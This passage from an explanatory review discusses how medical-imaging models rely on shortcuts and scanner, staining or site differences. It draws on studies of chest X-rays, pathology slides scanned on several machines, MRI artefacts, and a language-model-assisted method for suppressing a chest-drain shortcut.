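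Suppose the AUC is 0.90 on whole X-rays and 0.80 with the lungs covered. The lungs may contribute more than the difference of 0.10, because they and the rest of the image may carry some of the same information. The classifier might do equally well if it saw only the lungs. Information outside the lungs is enough for an AUC of 0.80, but some of it may be medically relevant. For example, an enlarged heart can accompany fluid in the lungs. A mask that follows the edge of the lungs also reveals their shape and size.

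Showing the network only the lungs removes markers and borders but leaves the scanner's contrast and sharpness. Zech and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it could identify NIH images from most individual regions. Covering one region, or showing only one, therefore rarely removes the hospital's signal.

Kelly and colleagues search for their minimal sets of pixels automatically with a program called ReX, which divides an image into four parts and tests every combination with the other parts covered. It then divides the combinations that preserve the classifier's answer into smaller parts and tests those in the same way. ReX repeats the whole search many times from different starting divisions. A stricter version looks for pixels that are enough on their own to produce the classifier's answer and whose removal changes it. If these pixels form a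 side marker rather than part of the lung, the classifier is using a shortcut on that image. Kelly and colleagues note that masks are less suitable for explaining a healthy result, because there is no finding to locate.

### Scanning the same tissue on several machines

Scanning the same tissue on several machines comes closest to changing only the scanner. Repeated X-rays would expose patients to extra radiation, but a microscope slide can be scanned on many machines. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 stained tissue slides on five scanners, aligned the images and cropped the same ten regions from each slide's images, producing 480 tissue samples with five images each.

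When images of the same tissue sample were not matched across scanners, the colours and activations from the five scanners overlapped so much that the scanners seemed similar. Subtracting each sample's values on one reference scanner from its values on the others removed the differences between samples that had hidden the scanner's effect. The scanners then formed clearly separate groups in the activations of a ResNet50 trained on everyday photographs.

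Ryu and colleagues also tested a model that labels each pixel as cancer, the supporting tissue around it, or background. For each of the ten pairs of scanners, they used the Dice score (the F1-score applied to pixels) to compare the model's labels for the same tissue.

The average over the ten pairs was 84.9 out of 100, but the worst pair reached only 75.6. The best training method tested varied the colours of the training images and penalised the model when its answer changed. It raised the average to 90.3 and the worst pair to 85.4, while accuracy on separate test images rose from 80.0 to 82.1.

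A model can be consistent across scanners without being accurate. For example, a model that labeled every pixel as background would give the same output on every scanner. When Ryu and colleagues weighted agreement between scanners too heavily in training, accuracy fell, which they attribute to trivial but consistent outputs. The dataset also has no second scan from the same machine. Such a scan would serve as a control, since focus, alignment and random noise can change a model's output even when the scanner stays the same.

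Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, tested a clinical prediction. They scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six scanners and used five large pretrained networks to predict whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. On the 224 specimens in the test set, the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. To measure how much the predictions depended on the scanner, they calculated

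variation = standard deviation of a specimen's scores / |mean of its scores|

and averaged it over the specimens. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.45. Only the scanner differed between a specimen's images, so these variations are direct evidence that the predictions depended on how the scanner had recorded the tissue.

The size of these differences is harder to interpret. The scores are log odds, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4 corresponds to probabilities of about 65% to 80%, which needn't change a diagnosis. But if a specimen's mean is close to zero, dividing by it makes even a small difference look very large. The share of specimens whose predicted mutation status changed between scanners would be easier to use.

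Carloni and colleagues reduced the variation by training an extra step to give similar activations to scans of the same specimen and different activations to scans of different specimens from the same scanner. For the network Phikon, variation fell from 0.39 to 0.12 and the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.77. For Gigapath, variation fell only from 0.45 to 0.41.

In two-dimensional plots of each network's activations, images from the same scanner tended to group together for every network except UNI. But UNI's predictions had a variation of 0.40, about the same as the other networks' predictions. A plot in which the scanners overlap is therefore poor evidence that a model's predictions don't depend on the scanner.

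### Staining and scanning separately

Slides from different hospitals differ in both staining and scanning. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects for 14 types of soft-tissue tumour, including sarcomas and similar-looking conditions. They cut neighbouring slices from one tumour of each type, had 30 hospitals stain them, and scanned the stained slices on three scanners. Measurements of the stain colours grouped mainly by scanner rather than by hospital.

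To test the scanner's effect on diagnosis, they took eight cases of each tumour type, all stained at one hospital, and scanned them on the same three machines. They trained a separate classifier on each scanner's images and tested all three on slides from an Aperio scanner. Since the three training sets showed the same slides, differences in performance must have come from scanning or from chance in training. In another test, they trained on slides stained at one hospital and tested on 813 slides stained at many hospitals, with all the slides scanned on Aperio machines. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses:

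| Network | Slides stained at one hospital | Slides stained at many hospitals | Effect of training on another scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | Stable |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | Stable |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | Noticeable drop |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | Noticeable drop |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | Noticeable drop |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | Noticeable drop |

Chai and colleagues call scanner variation a dominant source of lost performance. Their colour measurements support this better than the accuracies in the table do, because all the networks lost accuracy on slides from many hospitals even though the make of scanner was the same. Staining probably explains much of this loss, since adding 121 slides from other hospitals to the training data significantly improved UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5 and ResNet50. But the two test sets came from different patients, so harder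 cases may explain some of the loss.

UNI-v2 also contrasts with the older UNI. Its activations formed separate groups for the three scanners within each diagnosis, so it encoded the scanner, but its diagnostic accuracy hardly depended on which scanner had supplied the training images.

### Simulated artefacts and travelling volunteers

Altering a stored MRI scan gives researchers two versions of exactly the same moment, which scanning a patient twice can't do. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, added seven kinds of artefact, such as noise, blur and faint ghost copies of the head, to brain scans from 95 patients with tumours. They applied each artefact at five settings and compared five pretrained networks' activations on the clean and altered scans.

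Their main measure, called CKA, indicates whether the network still arranges the patients in the same way. If X and Y are tables of activations for the clean and altered scans, with one row per patient and each column's average subtracted, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

A value of 1 means the relative arrangement is unchanged. The most stable network was 3DINO, while values for BrainIAC came close to zero for artefacts such as ghosting.

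Because CKA subtracts the averages, it doesn't detect a scanner artefact that adds the same list of numbers to every patient's activations. CKA remains 1, even though the addition could lead a classifier to give every patient a higher score. AUC computed within a single scanner doesn't detect this kind of shift either.

A change in activations also doesn't necessarily change a diagnosis. Mielcarz and colleagues applied the same artefacts to a separate program that outlines brain tissue and tumours. Ghosting affected the program most. Dice agreement between its outlines on the clean and altered scans fell from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest, yet ghosting had little effect on the activations of three of the five networks. Sharp interference patterns had a large effect on four networks but only a moderate one on the program. The program doesn't use any of the five networks,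 so the comparison can't show how the changes in activations would affect a classifier built on those networks.

Real scanner differences are harder to isolate in MRI, but some studies scan the same volunteers at several sites. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (Avci, Borges and colleagues, 2026) uses such scans to test a method that redraws images in a common style. After redrawing, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the site fell from 79% to 42%, while the average error of a program that estimates age from brain scans barely changed, from 8.80 to 8.89 years. The redrawn scans therefore kept information about age while losing much of the information about the site.

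The average error doesn't show whether the age estimates depended on the site. One site's scans could make every volunteer look two years older and another's two years younger, with little effect on the average error. Comparing each volunteer's age estimates across sites would show this directly, which is the main advantage of scanning the same people at different sites.

### Rating features when every patient has a drain

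The tests above need some images in which the disease and the confound occur separately, or a way to make them. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied a training set without such images. Half of its 1,152 chest X-rays, drawn from the CheXpert collection, showed both a pneumothorax and a chest drain, and the other half showed neither, so the drain predicted the disease perfectly.

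The test set contained 25 patients for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. A classifier that detected only drains would be right for the 50 patients who had both or neither and wrong for the other 50. It would score 50% overall but zero on its worst group. Fel and colleagues therefore reported accuracy on the worst group. A linear classifier trained on the activations of RAD-DINO, a pretrained X-ray network, scored 33.3%. The same kind of classifier scored 56.0% when trained on equal numbers from all four groups.

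They then used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to look for the shortcut:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on RAD-DINO's activations, which gives 12,288 directions, and keep the 120 that best separate training X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without.
2. Have the language model describe what each direction highlights and rate from 0 to 10 how far it marks something other than evidence of a pneumothorax. Keep the directions with a rating of at least 8.
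3. Find X-rays that strongly or weakly activate these directions, separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax.
4. Calculate the main differences between the strongly and weakly activating X-rays in RAD-DINO's activations. These differences represent the suspected shortcut.
5. Train the linear classifier again, with a penalty for letting them influence its score.

In step 2, the language model gave 38 directions a rating of 8 or more. One corresponded to the oblique line of a chest drain. Others corresponded to heart-monitor leads, the black edge of the image, or printed text indicating whether the X-ray was portable or upright. When the researchers asked only about tubes and lines, 24 directions passed. With either set, several versions of the new classifier matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training.

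Reducing the influence of the suspected shortcut improved accuracy on the worst group, which is good evidence that the original classifier relied on it. It is weaker evidence that the new classifier detects pneumothorax well, because 56.0% is only slightly better than the 50% or so that guessing would give in each group. With 25 patients in a group, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so small differences from the balanced classifier mean little.

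The ratings could also be wrong. The edge of a collapsed lung and a tube can both appear as a thin line. If the language model rated a direction for the lung's edge as spurious, the penalty would remove evidence of the disease. Radiologists could check the 120 directions much more easily than all 12,288, preferably using X-rays that show a pneumothorax but no drain.

The method also relied on labelled data outside the training set. Fel and colleagues didn't use drain labels to decide which X-rays activated the suspected directions, but they took those X-rays from an extra set of 600 that they had balanced by pneumothorax and drain. They also used the four labelled groups in a validation set to choose the settings. If every patient with a pneumothorax in a hospital's collection had a drain, researchers couldn't build either set without first finding X-rays taken before treatment.
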